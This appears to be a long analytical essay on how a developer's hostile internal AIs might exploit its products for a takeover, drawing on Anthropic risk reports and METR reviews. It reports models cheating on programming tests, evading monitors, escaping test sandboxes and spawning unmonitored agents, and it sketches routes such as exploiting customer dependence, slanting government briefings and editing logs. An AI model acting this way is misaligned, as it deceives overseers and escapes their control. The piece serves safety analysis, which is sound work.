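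A doctor who can no longer spot growths unaided needs an AI, but not necessarily the same company's AI. If another supplier's system works as well, the hospital can switch to it without anyone relearning the skill. Lost skills would give one developer's AIs leverage for a takeover mainly if the alternatives were unavailable, or if the staff no longer knew enough to tell whether a replacement was any good.

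### Open threats and silent dependence

Internal AIs could exploit customers' dependence on the products by threatening to switch them off unless the AIs got what they wanted. But the threat would reveal the conflict to everyone. Customers would start replacing the products immediately, and governments would have a reason to seize the developer's data centers. If the AIs gave 76 days' notice, as OpenAI gave Cursor, the firm that needs 60 days to switch could finish in time and lose nothing. If they cut the firm off without warning, it would lose up to $12 million, but the AIs could no longer threaten a shutoff and could only offer to restore a service that nobody trusts.

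If AIs openly threatened to cut off services that a country's hospitals depended on unless their demands were met, the government would probably send soldiers to the data center. Governments have reacted strongly even to ordinary disputes with companies run by people. In February 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company wouldn't supply a model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*. The Defense Department and its partners then had to stop using Anthropic's products.

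Dependence can also help AIs that make no threats. If thousands of businesses rely on a model, the people who could shut it down have a strong reason to hope that a warning sign is a false alarm. Customers may also complain loudly once they hear that the model might be shut down.

Silent dependence suits a hidden takeover better than a threat of withdrawal does, because the AIs only need to be useful, which is what the developer built them to be. They don't have to reveal an aim, agree on a demand or even know that customers are becoming dependent. Customers then argue for keeping the model because they benefit from it. Attachment to the model can also lead them to do this. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a study of several generations of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

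Silent dependence only gives the AIs more time. A company that keeps a suspect model running for three more months has not given it authority over anything new. Delay therefore supports premise 5, that the effects last long enough to matter, but the AIs still need a way to use the extra months.

### A suspect model with paying customers

Suppose a developer's auditors find that the main model it sells to businesses sometimes gives advice that seems to protect the developer's AIs from oversight. They think there is a one in ten chance that this reflects a hidden aim, and that otherwise it is a harmless quirk of training. A thousand firms like the one in the earlier example use the model. Withdrawing it would cost them $1 billion in total if they can switch in 5 days, and $12 billion if they need 60 days.

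In the $12 billion case, executives would be weighing a certain and enormous loss against a danger that probably isn't real. They might reasonably ask for another month of tests. But more customers would build the model into their work during that month, which would make withdrawing it more expensive. If the tests were inconclusive, the executives would face the same decision again with more money at stake.

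GPT-4o is the closest real case. OpenAI had presented GPT-5 as an improvement partly because it produced less unhealthy emotional reliance, yet it brought GPT-4o back when users protested. As a compromise, from September 2025 OpenAI could move a sensitive conversation to another model, whichever one the user had picked. In November a member of its technical staff publicly called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", according to Wu, but the model stayed in ChatGPT for three more months. OpenAI kept a model with known problems in service because some customers wanted it. However, nobody claimed that GPT-4o had a hidden aim, and OpenAI might have acted faster if someone had.

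A good fallback makes the decision far easier. During the Fable 5 suspension, customers still had Opus 4.8. But if the suspicious behavior came from training data both models shared, the older model would be suspect too, and customers would need a model from a different developer.

The developer may also depend on the model more than any customer does. Under limited dominance, suspending its AIs would stop its research, its software maintenance and perhaps the investigation itself. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it gave up future sales, but no customer had built anything on the model. A developer would find it much harder to switch off the AIs that run the company. Under full dominance, outsiders would have to make the decision. The Fable 5 order suggests that a government can act within hours, though that order came before many people relied on the model.

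### Rival suppliers

The argument against this leverage is that customers can leave. The best model changes often. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed in July, and by December Grok Build was offering the GPT-6 family. A firm that wants the best model has to keep switching, so it gets practice at doing so.

Open-weight models limit dependence further, because a developer can't recall a file that a customer has already downloaded. Epoch AI, a research organization, estimated in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Losing the leading model would then set a customer back by about that much, which most businesses could survive. Anthropic found that Kimi K2.7, an open-weight Chinese model, could identify the same software flaws that had led to the Fable 5 order.

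Many firms also use several suppliers already. Aditya Verma, a co-founder of the Indian astrology company Astroyogi, told Mint that his company sends different tasks to different providers and keeps switching between them. He added that the most advanced closed models are still ahead in several areas, so open-weight models are only part of the answer.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more general reason for doubt. They argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, because organizations have to change how they work before they gain much from it, and because people are rightly slow to trust it with dangerous tasks. Factory owners, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and production lines around it. More than a billion people may have tried a chatbot, but trying one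 creates far less dependence than reorganizing a hospital's wards around it. On this view, deep dependence would develop slowly enough for regulators and customers to prepare.

I find this persuasive about the next few years and less so about what comes after them.

 

Slow adoption makes dependence on AI agents rarer, but it may also make that dependence harder to reverse where it does occur. An organization that spends ten years rebuilding itself around AI agents may need a long time to undo the work, just as a factory redesigned around electric motors couldn't go back to steam in a week.

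Custom integrations are one reason switching takes longer than it seems. A firm may have written hundreds of prompts to suit one model, connected its agents to a dozen internal systems and had lawyers approve the arrangement. An equally capable replacement might still fail in ways that take weeks to find. Stored data adds to the delay. An assistant that holds three years of a company's conversations and preferences is more useful than a new one, and the company may be unable to export everything in a form that another developer can use.

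Rivals may also lack the computing power to serve all the displaced customers at once. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer with 40% of the market goes offline and the rivals holding the other 60% can each serve 10% more than they do now. Together they could absorb another 6% of the market, or 15% of the customers who lost service. Computing power is short in practice. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic rationed it among its own subscribers, and an engineer there said it would rejoin the standard plans when "capacity allows", according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

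A shortage like this wouldn't have to last, because the suspect developer's chips would still exist. If humans controlled the data centers, they could load an older model or a rival's onto the same machines and serve hospitals before casual users. How long the switch took would depend on contracts, security checks and whether anyone had practiced it. Companies routinely practice restoring their data from backups, and they could practice replacing an AI supplier in the same way.

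## Agents inside customers' systems and the customers' control over them

The last claim in premise 3 is that a developer's products can act inside other organizations. If they can, internal AIs might gain leverage there without persuading anyone or making anyone dependent. A chatbot is poorly suited to this because it affects a company only through the person who reads its answer, who can ignore it, whereas an agent has its own access to the company's systems.

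### What agents can do that chatbots can't

A company that uses an agent usually gives it some combination of login credentials, permission to edit code, a way to send messages, and the job of preparing material for decisions. The credentials let the agent do anything the account allows. Code the agent has edited keeps running after the agent has finished, so a harmful change could outlast the company's contract with the developer. Someone who receives a message from the agent may assume a colleague wrote it.

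Preparing decisions is closest to what a chatbot does, since a person still makes the choice. But a manager who asks an agent to compare 30 suppliers and recommend three will probably never look at the other 27.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues tested leading models as agents in high-stakes simulations. In some cases the agents changed code covertly, helped users commit fraud, or mislabeled transcripts in a way that would affect what happened later. The mislabeling is the most instructive case here because companies would readily give agents the routine work of labeling records, and everyone who later uses the records relies on the labels. These were selected cases from invented scenarios, so they show that current models can behave this way, but not how often they would in a real workplace.

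### One fault at a bank

Suppose a bank's software sometimes sends a rent payment twice when the due date falls on a public holiday, and an engineer asks a coding agent to fix it.

The developer has already made its main decisions by then. It trained the model, wrote the agent's standing instructions and chose the default settings, such as which commands the agent can run without asking. The bank chose this agent over a rival's and decided which parts of its code the agent could read and change. It also kept the agent out of the live payments system and gave it a copy of the software filled with invented customers.

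The engineer decides how to describe the fault. The developer's program then selects what to send to the model, and the agent decides which files to open next. The agent finds that two of the bank's programs calculate the next working day differently. It could correct the bank's shared calendar, which 14 other programs use, or patch only the payments program. It chooses the patch, which is reasonable, but nobody at the bank may learn that there was an alternative unless the agent mentions it.

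Next, the agent needs a software tool that isn't on the bank's approved list. The bank's rules determine whether it has to ask the engineer, who can approve or refuse. The agent then runs the bank's tests, and two fail. It can keep working or report that the failures are unrelated to its change.

Current models don't always make that last choice honestly. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks, and often wrote reasoning that excused an unfinished solution, for example by calling a problem unlikely to affect the core of the program. This looks more like cutting corners than plotting, but it could still leave a bank with a half-fixed payments system.

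Finally, the agent writes a summary of its work. A second engineer reads the changed lines and decides whether to accept them. Another team decides when to release the new version, watches for double payments, and can restore the old version.

The agent makes the most decisions in this example, but the bank makes the ones that allow the change to affect real money. The developer makes hardly any during the work. So to exploit this task, the developer's internal AIs would have to build something into the agent beforehand, or change the model, the program or its instructions during the job. They would also need to know that this bank was worth targeting.

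The second engineer is the bank's best protection, but also the easiest to overload. She can read 40 changed lines carefully in an afternoon. If ten agents send her 4,000 lines a day, she will have to rely on the agents' summaries for most of those lines.

### Sabotage at other AI developers

Other AI developers and major governments matter more to a takeover than banks do as customers. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report lists eight pathways by which misaligned actions by Claude could contribute to a later catastrophe. Six concern what Claude might do with its access at Anthropic, and the other two concern these two kinds of customer.

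The first customer pathway covers organizations with enough money and equipment to train leading AI models. If Claude did important research there, it could do what Anthropic worries about within its own organization: put less than full effort into safety work, alter results, leave weaknesses in code or corrupt the data used to train the next model. For example, if a rival used Claude to write the tests that check its new model for deception, and a test looked sound but measured the wrong thing, the rival might release a model it should have held back.

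Anthropic rates each pathway by how often the model would have to misbehave and how complicated the misbehavior would have to be. It rates both as "varied" for the pathway involving other developers, presumably because that pathway covers so many kinds of sabotage. One altered result might be enough to mislead a research team, while holding back effort would make little difference unless the model did it repeatedly.

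Anthropic gives three reasons to think the risk is small. First, it found no sign that Claude has coherent goals that would lead it to sabotage anyone, and it doesn't expect this to change when Claude works for another developer, though it bases that expectation on a few "very lightweight" tests. Second, steps toward serious harm would have a fairly good chance of being visible to the rival's staff, either in the model's written reasoning or because its actions were clumsy or made no sense. Anthropic calls both protections moderate. Third, its terms forbid customers to use Claude to build competing frontier models, which probably prevents large, long-running projects of that kind. It calls this protection weak because customers' privacy limits how well it can enforce the rule.

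METR agreed that this pathway adds little risk and found Anthropic's reasoning sufficient. But it wanted Anthropic to restore a condition for applying the assessment to later models, that no other major developer is using Claude at scale. The 2025 version had depended explicitly on this condition, and the 2026 version left it out. METR was concerned that another developer might have weaker safeguards than Anthropic's and so give Claude better opportunities for sabotage.

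If a takeover starts inside one AI developer, rival developers are an obvious target, because they are among the few organizations that could recognize what had gone wrong with the first developer's AIs or build one strong enough to oppose them. AIs with plenty of money could try to bribe a rival's employee, but the employee might report them, whereas a coding agent that the rival had bought would already be working inside its systems. This is one of the better answers to premise 6, which requires products to offer something that the AIs couldn't get more easily with money. However, a rival developer employs many people who know how models misbehave and have good reason to be suspicious of a competitor's.

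### Sabotage of government decisions

In the second customer pathway, a model helps determine which information and ideas reach important officials, and uses this influence to steer what the government does. Anthropic believes that, AI developers aside, governments account for a large majority of the risk.

Suppose a ministry receives 900 public comments on a proposal to inspect AI data centers, and an agent condenses them into three pages for the minister. The agent could describe engineers' objections in detail and reduce their supporting arguments to one line, while keeping every sentence accurate. But the minister also hears from advisers, other ministries and lobbyists, and she may have already made up her mind, so one slanted summary probably wouldn't change much.

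Anthropic rates the required frequency as high because the model would have to choose what to show the right people across many interactions with decision-makers and their advisers. It would have to do this subtly enough that no one became concerned. Anthropic rates the complexity as moderate.

A model that slants briefings only in odd circumstances wouldn't do it often enough to matter, and testing would probably have caught one that did it all the time. Anthropic therefore treats the lack of any consistent tendency toward sabotage as a strong protection in governments, though only a moderate one at rival developers. It also expects governments to adopt new technology cautiously and give Claude more limited work than Anthropic does, which it considers a moderate protection. It considers monitoring a weak protection in governments because Anthropic can see much less of what happens in their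 systems than in its own, and catching slanted advice would depend on officials noticing that a recommendation was clumsy or inexplicable.

METR mostly agreed with Anthropic about governments, but recorded a significant issue with the reasoning. Anthropic's case relies on its tests of Claude's behavior, and METR didn't think those tests were sensitive enough, partly because models can recognize when they are being tested. METR had also found several kinds of misbehavior that the tests had missed, though none was severe. If the tests are unreliable, that most affects the protection that Anthropic calls strong.

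Anthropic makes an exception for hidden behavior that an adversary plants in the model. It had seen no successful example and thought success unlikely, but its limited view of government work makes it hard to run realistic tests that would catch such behavior. This exception is closer to the argument from products than the rest of the pathway is, because Anthropic was mainly asking whether Claude might go wrong by itself. Hostile AIs inside the company would be an adversary with access to the training process, which would put them in a much better position than any outside attacker.

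The assessment also assumes that no major government relies on Claude so heavily that the model could sway high-stakes decisions. Anthropic would reconsider if it had credible evidence that any system based on a language model was in such a position in a major government that uses Claude. Without inside knowledge of that government, the company might learn of this late.

In its first review, of a February draft, METR also objected that a bad tendency might spread among copies working for customers and then reach Anthropic. METR removed the objection from its March review after Anthropic revised the text.

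METR was a fairly independent reviewer, but it had signed a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the whole review. In the end, METR only reworded one minor point. METR also acknowledged that it would have been less confident in its conclusion if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### How the ratings changed

Anthropic first assessed these pathways in October 2025, in what it called practice for future obligations. Bowman, Wagner and two colleagues (2025) wrote the main report. One of those colleagues was Holden Karnofsky, whose Cold Takes essay supplied the estimate of 300 million AI copies. METR (2025) reviewed that report too. The main report covered nine pathways, and the last two involved customers. By February, Anthropic had dropped one of the other seven, which concerned leaks that would sabotage the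 developer, and had kept both customer pathways.

| Date | Models at the center of the assessment | Pathways through customers | Anthropic's overall rating of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Opus 4 and others in use that summer | Two of nine | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Two of eight | Very low, but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | None | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
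| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and Model 2 | Two of eight | Low |

In April, Anthropic dropped the customer pathways from its risk assessment. According to its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Mythos Preview was available only to a small set of outside customers, which reduced the risk from outside use enough to leave it out. The decision was defensible, but it treats the number of customers as a measure of the danger. A limited release offers less protection than it seems to if one of the few customers is a government or a rival developer.

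In August Anthropic restored the two pathways and raised the overall rating from "very low" to "low", as The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported. The ratings cover all the pathways together, so the increase doesn't mean that Anthropic had become more worried about customers in particular. It argued that the risk from outside organizations is lower because they use its models less heavily and more conservatively than it does.

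The rating also rose despite a narrower definition of the threat. Anthropic's February definition included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April and August versions excluded honest mistakes.

The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, went through the August argument claim by claim. By his account, Anthropic's reasoning pointed to "very low", but the company chose "low" because it had become less certain. Much of the reasoning depends on the models being bad at acting covertly, and Anthropic conceded that many of its other claims would fail if that were false. This matters especially for the customer pathways, because Anthropic relies on customers to notice strange reasoning or clumsy behavior in their own systems, and a model that was good at acting covertly would show neither.

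Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can appoint some of the company's directors, has been able to request an outside review of each Risk Report, according to Anthropic (2026). thezvi noted that the Trust hadn't requested one for the August report and urged it to do so next time.

### What the customer controls

Customers can limit what an agent does regardless of what it intends, so they don't have to wait for Anthropic's next rating. This is a strong objection to the takeover argument, and it rests on a practice much older than AI. Banks assume that any employee might be dishonest. A programmer who changes the payments system can't put the change into use alone, a clerk can't approve his own transfers, and the system records what everyone does. These controls work even if the bank doesn't know which employees are dishonest. The bank can treat an agent the same way,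 as a quick, able contractor it has no particular reason to trust. The agent would have only the access the bank gave it, whatever the developer's internal AIs had planned.

The table lists the main safeguards and asks of each whether it would survive the worst case, in which hostile AIs control the developer.

| Safeguard | What the customer decides | Does it still work if the developer is compromised? |
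|---|---|---|
| Limited permissions | Which files, accounts and commands the agent can use | Yes, if the customer's own systems enforce the limits |
| Isolated environment | Where the agent runs and what it can connect to | Yes, if someone other than the developer set it up and tested it |
| Human approval | Which actions have to wait for a person | Partly, since the person can refuse but may be relying on the agent's explanation |
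| The customer's own logs | What to record and who reads it | Yes for what the agent did, no for why it did it |
| Version pinning | When to move to a new model version | Only weakly, if the developer runs the model |
| Hosting elsewhere | Who runs the model | Yes against later changes, no against an aim already in the model |
| A second supplier's model as reviewer | Which model checks the agent's work | Yes, unless the second supplier is compromised too |

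The first row doesn't distinguish limits set in the developer's program from limits set in the customer's own systems. An agent program might have a setting that makes it ask before deleting files, but the developer can update the program. If a bank instead gives the agent an account that has no right to delete anything, the bank's database will reject any delete command the program sends. Large companies have staff who set up accounts this way, but a dentist's office with five employees will probably accept the developer's defaults, and then most of its control over the agent depends on the developer behaving well.

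Isolation works when people set it up correctly, but even specialists make mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), its models broke into real computer systems because of a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company ran. thezvi reports that models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times in that testing. Those models were doing hacking exercises with their usual safeguards deliberately turned off. An agent repairing a payments program would have far less reason to try to break out, but the bank would be relying on the same kind of isolation to contain it.

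A bank's own logs would record that an agent opened a customer's file at 2:14 p.m., but not why. To find out, the bank would have to read the model's written reasoning, which comes from the developer's system and may not reflect the model's actual reasons. METR's preliminary results suggested that Opus 4.5 could sometimes evade a monitor even with written reasoning turned off. It is safer for a company using an agent to decide in advance which actions are unacceptable and look for those than to judge whether the agent's reasons sound good.

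#### Version pinning and outside hosting

Version pinning lets the bank test one version of a model on its own work for a month and keep using that version while the developer releases newer ones. Pinning would have spared a customer a surprise like the GPT-4o flattery update. It also gives other customers time to find faults in a new version before the bank adopts it.

Pinning freezes the model but not the program around it. The Claude Code bug of spring 2026 was in that program, so pinning the model wouldn't have prevented it, and a careful customer has to control updates to the program too. If the pinned version has a hidden aim, the bank will keep using it until it upgrades, and will miss any correction the developer makes in the meantime. Developers also eventually retire old versions, so pinning only postpones the decision whether to trust a new one.

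If the pinned model runs on the developer's machines, the bank can repeat its old tests to check whether the model has changed, but a small change might not affect the results. Under limited dominance this is a reasonable risk to take, because the change could happen only if people at the developer approved it or failed to notice it.

A customer that holds the model file can check for itself whether the model has changed. It can compute a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and compute it again later. If even one number in the model has changed, the hash will be different. Any company can do this with an open-weight model on its own computers. Large cloud companies run some closed models for the developer's customers. The cloud company could then compare the hashes, and the customer would be trusting it instead of the developer. How much safer this is depends on whether the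 developer can still send changes to the cloud company's machines.

Neither arrangement protects against a secret loyalty that was already in the model file when it arrived, because the hash would still match. Moving the model elsewhere does cut it off from new instructions, though, which makes it much harder to turn the loyalty into a plan to act at a particular time.

#### A second supplier's model

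The cheapest way to check thousands of lines of code is to have another AI read them. But a reviewer that is a copy of the agent might respond to the same hidden signal. METR raised this possibility about Anthropic's own monitors. It recommended that important internal reviews, such as checks on whether a training exercise rewards a model for seeking power, use several different language models and ideally have people verify the results. A bank could likewise have one developer's model write its code and another developer's model review it.

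Having a rival developer's model review an agent's changes would still be a safeguard if AIs controlled the agent's developer, because they would have no authority over the rival. They would have to make a harmful change look harmless to a model they hadn't trained. The main limitation is that different companies' models learn from much the same public text and may overlook the same problems. Suppose each of two models misses 10% of harmful changes. If their errors were unrelated, both would miss 1% of harmful changes. If they always missed the same ones, both would miss 10%, and the second model would add nothing. Real pairs fall somewhere in between, and a customer could estimate where by planting known faults and counting how many both models miss.

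The reviewer also sees only what the customer shows it. In the bank example, it could find an error in the patch, but it might need the rest of the code to notice that the agent had bypassed the shared calendar without saying so.

### The price of control

A bank that used all of these safeguards would leave the developer's internal AIs with very little leverage over it, but its agent would be slow and expensive. The bank would have to maintain the restricted accounts, read the logs, test each new version and pay the second supplier. When an agent asks for wider access, it usually would finish sooner with it, so a competitor that grants the access will release its software first.

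Access therefore tends to grow through many sensible decisions. An agent that has fixed 200 faults without trouble has earned some trust, and a manager who still made it wait for approval each time might look foolish. Its record is a good guide to ordinary errors, which turn up at a fairly steady rate, but a poor guide to whether it will misbehave once it has something worth taking, since an agent waiting for that chance would also do the 200 repairs well.

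Anthropic's February report describes two illustrative cases at opposite ends of this process. It calls serious sabotage very unlikely if models can't reliably do complex technical work and people are heavily involved in reviewing their output. It calls sabotage "highly plausible" if models routinely carry out major technical work with very little oversight, as a senior employee would, though this depends on the models' goals and on how well people monitor them. A customer can move from the first case toward the second even if the model stays the same.

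### How people supervise agents in practice

Anthropic studied this movement in February 2026, mainly with data from its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without approving each action in about 20% of their sessions. Among people who had used it for hundreds of sessions, the share was above 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more. They stopped the agent partway through its work in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for people who had just started. (A turn is the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next.)

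Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch what the agent is doing and intervene when something looks wrong. If they were simply becoming careless, they would probably interrupt less as they approved fewer steps.

This may well be an improvement. Suppose an agent takes 300 actions in a day, nearly all of them as harmless as opening a file. Approving each one after 15 seconds' thought would take 75 minutes, and by the fiftieth most people would be clicking without reading. If only five of the actions are hard to undo, a person could review just those for five minutes each, which would take 25 minutes and protect the bank better.

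Another possible explanation for the figures is that people who distrusted the agent gave up on it early. Those who remained for hundreds of sessions would then be more trusting than the average beginner, even if nobody had changed their habits. More experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which give them more reasons to interrupt the agent.

Even on Anthropic's reading, the interruptions are better evidence that people are paying attention than that they would catch sabotage. People stop an agent because it has misunderstood the request, is taking too long, or has started editing the wrong file. A harmful change inside an otherwise good repair gives them no reason to stop it. A second engineer who reviews the finished code matters more for catching such a change than the engineer who watches the agent write it.

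The same study covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's API. About 73% of the actions seemed to have a person involved in some way, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are rough because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic often can't see what a customer's software does after the model responds. At the 0.8% rate, ten million actions would include 80,000 that seemed irreversible.

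Most organizations have so far given agents less to do than advertised. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 23% of respondents said their organization was scaling up an agent somewhere in the business, and another 39% were experimenting with one. No more than about 10% were scaling agents in any single part of the business, such as finance or marketing. Agents have spread since then, but "somewhere in the business" could still mean that one team uses an agent to answer routine questions about passwords. Such an agent has credentials, but they would provide almost nothing useful for a takeover.

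Programming accounted for nearly half of the agent activity in Anthropic's study, and it is probably the easiest kind of work to supervise. Programmers keep every old version of their code, test each change automatically and expect a colleague to read it. An official who receives a three-page briefing from an agent has no automatic test for what it left out. If agents move from programming to work like writing briefings, customers can keep the same permissions and approval steps and still lose much of their ability to tell when something is wrong.

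## Who would notice products being misused by the developer's own AIs

Premise 5 is that the products' effects last long enough to matter before anyone stops them. The time needed depends on the aim. A slant meant to decide an election has to last for a week or two, while a gradual change in how officials think about AI might take years.

Developers watch for customers who misuse their models, for instance to write malicious software, and for misconduct by the models themselves. Users, business customers, researchers, evaluators and journalists outside the company see what the products do and can compare results. People call all of this monitoring, so a developer can truthfully claim to monitor its products even if it has never looked for manipulation by its own AIs.

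### Watching the customers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether a bill on inspecting AI data centers is a good idea, and internal AIs have arranged for the answer to dwell on the cost of inspections. Software designed to catch dangerous requests would work as intended and let the conversation through, because the question is ordinary and the answer contains nothing dangerous.

Much of the monitoring that developers describe publicly looks for misuse by customers. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that it tried to stop people from using Claude to make biological or chemical weapons by filtering conversations as they happened, checking others afterwards, paying outsiders to find ways around the filters and gathering intelligence on attackers. If the developer's own AIs were manipulating people, customers would instead be the victims.

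The filters might still stop an agent from breaking into computers, whether a person or an AI initiated the attempt. Anthropic re-examined three incidents in which its models had attacked real systems during tests and found that Fable 5's hacking filters would have blocked all three.

Misuse filters can also stop working for a long time without anyone noticing. Anthropic's filters against biological weapons were off for some contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026, The Next Web reported. The setting that turned them off also stopped the system from recording what they would have flagged, according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no evidence of worrying misuse. This failure was an accident, but AIs in control of a company could cause a similar one on purpose.

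### Watching the models

In the same February report, Anthropic stated that for outside users it had no "sabotage-oriented monitoring" beyond ordinary ways to report a problem, which relied on users and researchers to come forward voluntarily. Inside the company, software checked a sample of most employees' work with Claude Code, some agents ran under monitors that could block risky actions, and a person had to review code before it entered a shared codebase. But Anthropic had not tested its automatic monitors from end to end.

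Focusing on internal use makes some sense even for a threat that works through products. Before a chatbot can mislead ten million people, something inside the company has to change it, and one edit is much easier to examine than ten million conversations. An engineer can spot an unexplained line in a system prompt without having to recognize a slant in any particular answer. Under limited dominance, catching the change inside the company is probably the best chance of stopping the manipulation.

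Anthropic's August 2026 report, which thezvi quotes at length, describes this internal monitoring in more detail. The monitors check for severe deception of users, deliberate sabotage, attempts to weaken security or avoid observation, and anything that contributes to the eight risk pathways. Those pathways include tampering with the next model's training data but not swaying the general public through a chatbot. Claude models filter for suspicious cases, and researchers then read about 50 of them a week. One filtering stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two instances it also discarded most of the genuine alarms.

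Some internal work was outside this system. In one incident, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive group of computers, and it started other agents that nobody was monitoring. One of them deleted a large number of jobs running there, and people found out only because the jobs were gone. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but has no monitoring record to check. Slanted advice would be harder to notice than missing jobs. After the hacking incidents, Anthropic extended its automatic monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents.

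Those hacking incidents are the best evidence on how long misconduct can go unnoticed in a developer's own records. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The Office of Rep. Casar then asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there were no others. There was a fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic found in August while staff were gathering material for METR. The first search had missed the transcripts that contained it. A later search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

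All four cases involved agents in hacking tests, so they don't show that Anthropic would miss the same behavior in a product, where customers might have complained within hours. On the other hand, Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done, and a model with a hidden aim would have strong reason to conceal it. thezvi was unimpressed by Anthropic's argument that it would notice if its models went badly wrong, since it noticed these cases only when trouble at OpenAI prompted it to look.

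Monitors may also miss misuse even when they check the right place. When Anthropic ran newer monitors on the old transcripts, those that read a model's written reasoning would have missed Mythos 5 publishing a malicious software package, because they too accepted its claim that it was in a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this kind of behavior.

Under full dominance, nobody could rely on these monitors, because the AIs would be running them. Full dominance could also easily bring about two of the circumstances that Anthropic said would cast doubt on its February assessment. One was a model working in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. The other was a critical safety function in which models did nearly all the work and no human expert reviewed it closely.

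### The conflict over stored conversations

Finding a pattern across many conversations requires a record of them, and many business customers don't want one kept. Under zero data retention, the developer doesn't store a customer's prompts and outputs after returning the answer. A hospital might insist on this to protect its patients, and a law firm to protect its clients.

Zero data retention also gives some protection against hostile AIs at the developer. They couldn't search last month's conversations to learn which official was in debt or which company was about to run out of cash. But if they had manipulated the hospital's staff last month, the developer would have no conversations for an investigator to read.

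Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required businesses that use its Mythos-class models, which include Fable, to let it store their data for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Its consumer apps already stored conversations. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests. For example, each step of a spying campaign can look like a harmless task. The August report added that attackers had used stolen accounts against the customers who owned them, and that Anthropic had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests.

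Both reasons concern human attackers, but the records could also help someone investigate the model. An investigator couldn't tell from one answer whether the model favors a particular supplier, but might find a consistent preference across 5,000 answers.

Thirty days is a short time in which to notice misuse. Anthropic could find a January incident in August because it had kept the transcripts of its own tests. If the same thing had happened in a business customer's conversation under the 30-day rule, the company would normally have deleted the record by the beginning of March. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep material flagged by its automated systems for up to two years, but those systems would have to recognize the problem first.

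Customers in regulated industries found the 30-day rule difficult. In September, Anthropic announced an alternative developed with more than 100 of them, including large banks. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which customers can store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the conversations for serious misuse, such as hacking attempts or signs of stolen passwords, and sends any warning to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

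OpenAI is also trying to detect misuse without keeping the data. In August it was testing Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns of misuse across related interactions and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Like Anthropic's rule, the system is designed to catch customers who misuse the model.

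If the developer is the suspect, who holds the records matters more than what the developer's software looks for. A bank that stores its own conversations could have a rival company's model check them for a slant that no Anthropic scanner was built to find. It could do this even if hostile AIs had taken over Anthropic and switched off its scanners. With OpenAI's system, an investigator would have to rely on whatever the customer had chosen to save.

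Ordinary chatbot users have less protection. The developer stores their conversations on its own machines, so AIs that controlled the developer would also control the main archive. Users can take screenshots, but few save an answer that seemed reasonable.

### What outsiders can compare

Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery and Grok's digressions about South Africa because a single answer could be strange enough to post online. A mild slant is noticeable only to someone who looks at many answers together, which few users do. A company whose agents write 10,000 supplier comparisons a year could do this, and so could a researcher like Parikh.

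However, a researcher's tests are becoming less representative of what other people see. Assistants increasingly remember their users, so two people can get different answers to the same question for good reasons. A legislator's assistant might slant its answers while a researcher's new account gets balanced ones. To detect this, researchers would need a range of people to share their real conversations voluntarily, and legislators may be among the least willing to share theirs.

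Evaluators can learn more if the developer gives them access. According to Anthropic, METR's agreement to investigate the hacking incidents initially runs for eight weeks and gives METR wide access to transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents. Employees may also share confidential information with METR. This is far more than a journalist or a member of Congress can usually obtain. But the transcripts come from Anthropic's systems, and hostile AIs in full control of those systems could edit them before METR saw them. The AIs could also refuse access, although a company that suddenly turned away its usual evaluators would attract suspicion.

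### The chance that someone reports it

Whether anyone reports the manipulation depends heavily on the number of conversations. Suppose each manipulated conversation has a one-in-a-million chance of leading someone to recognize the manipulation and report it. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one report after n of them is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. The last column of the table gives the chance of at least five reports, in case it takes that many for somebody to see a pattern.

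| Manipulated conversations | Average number of reports | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | Practically zero |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% | Practically zero |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 0.4% |
| 10 million | 10 | Over 99.99% | 97% |

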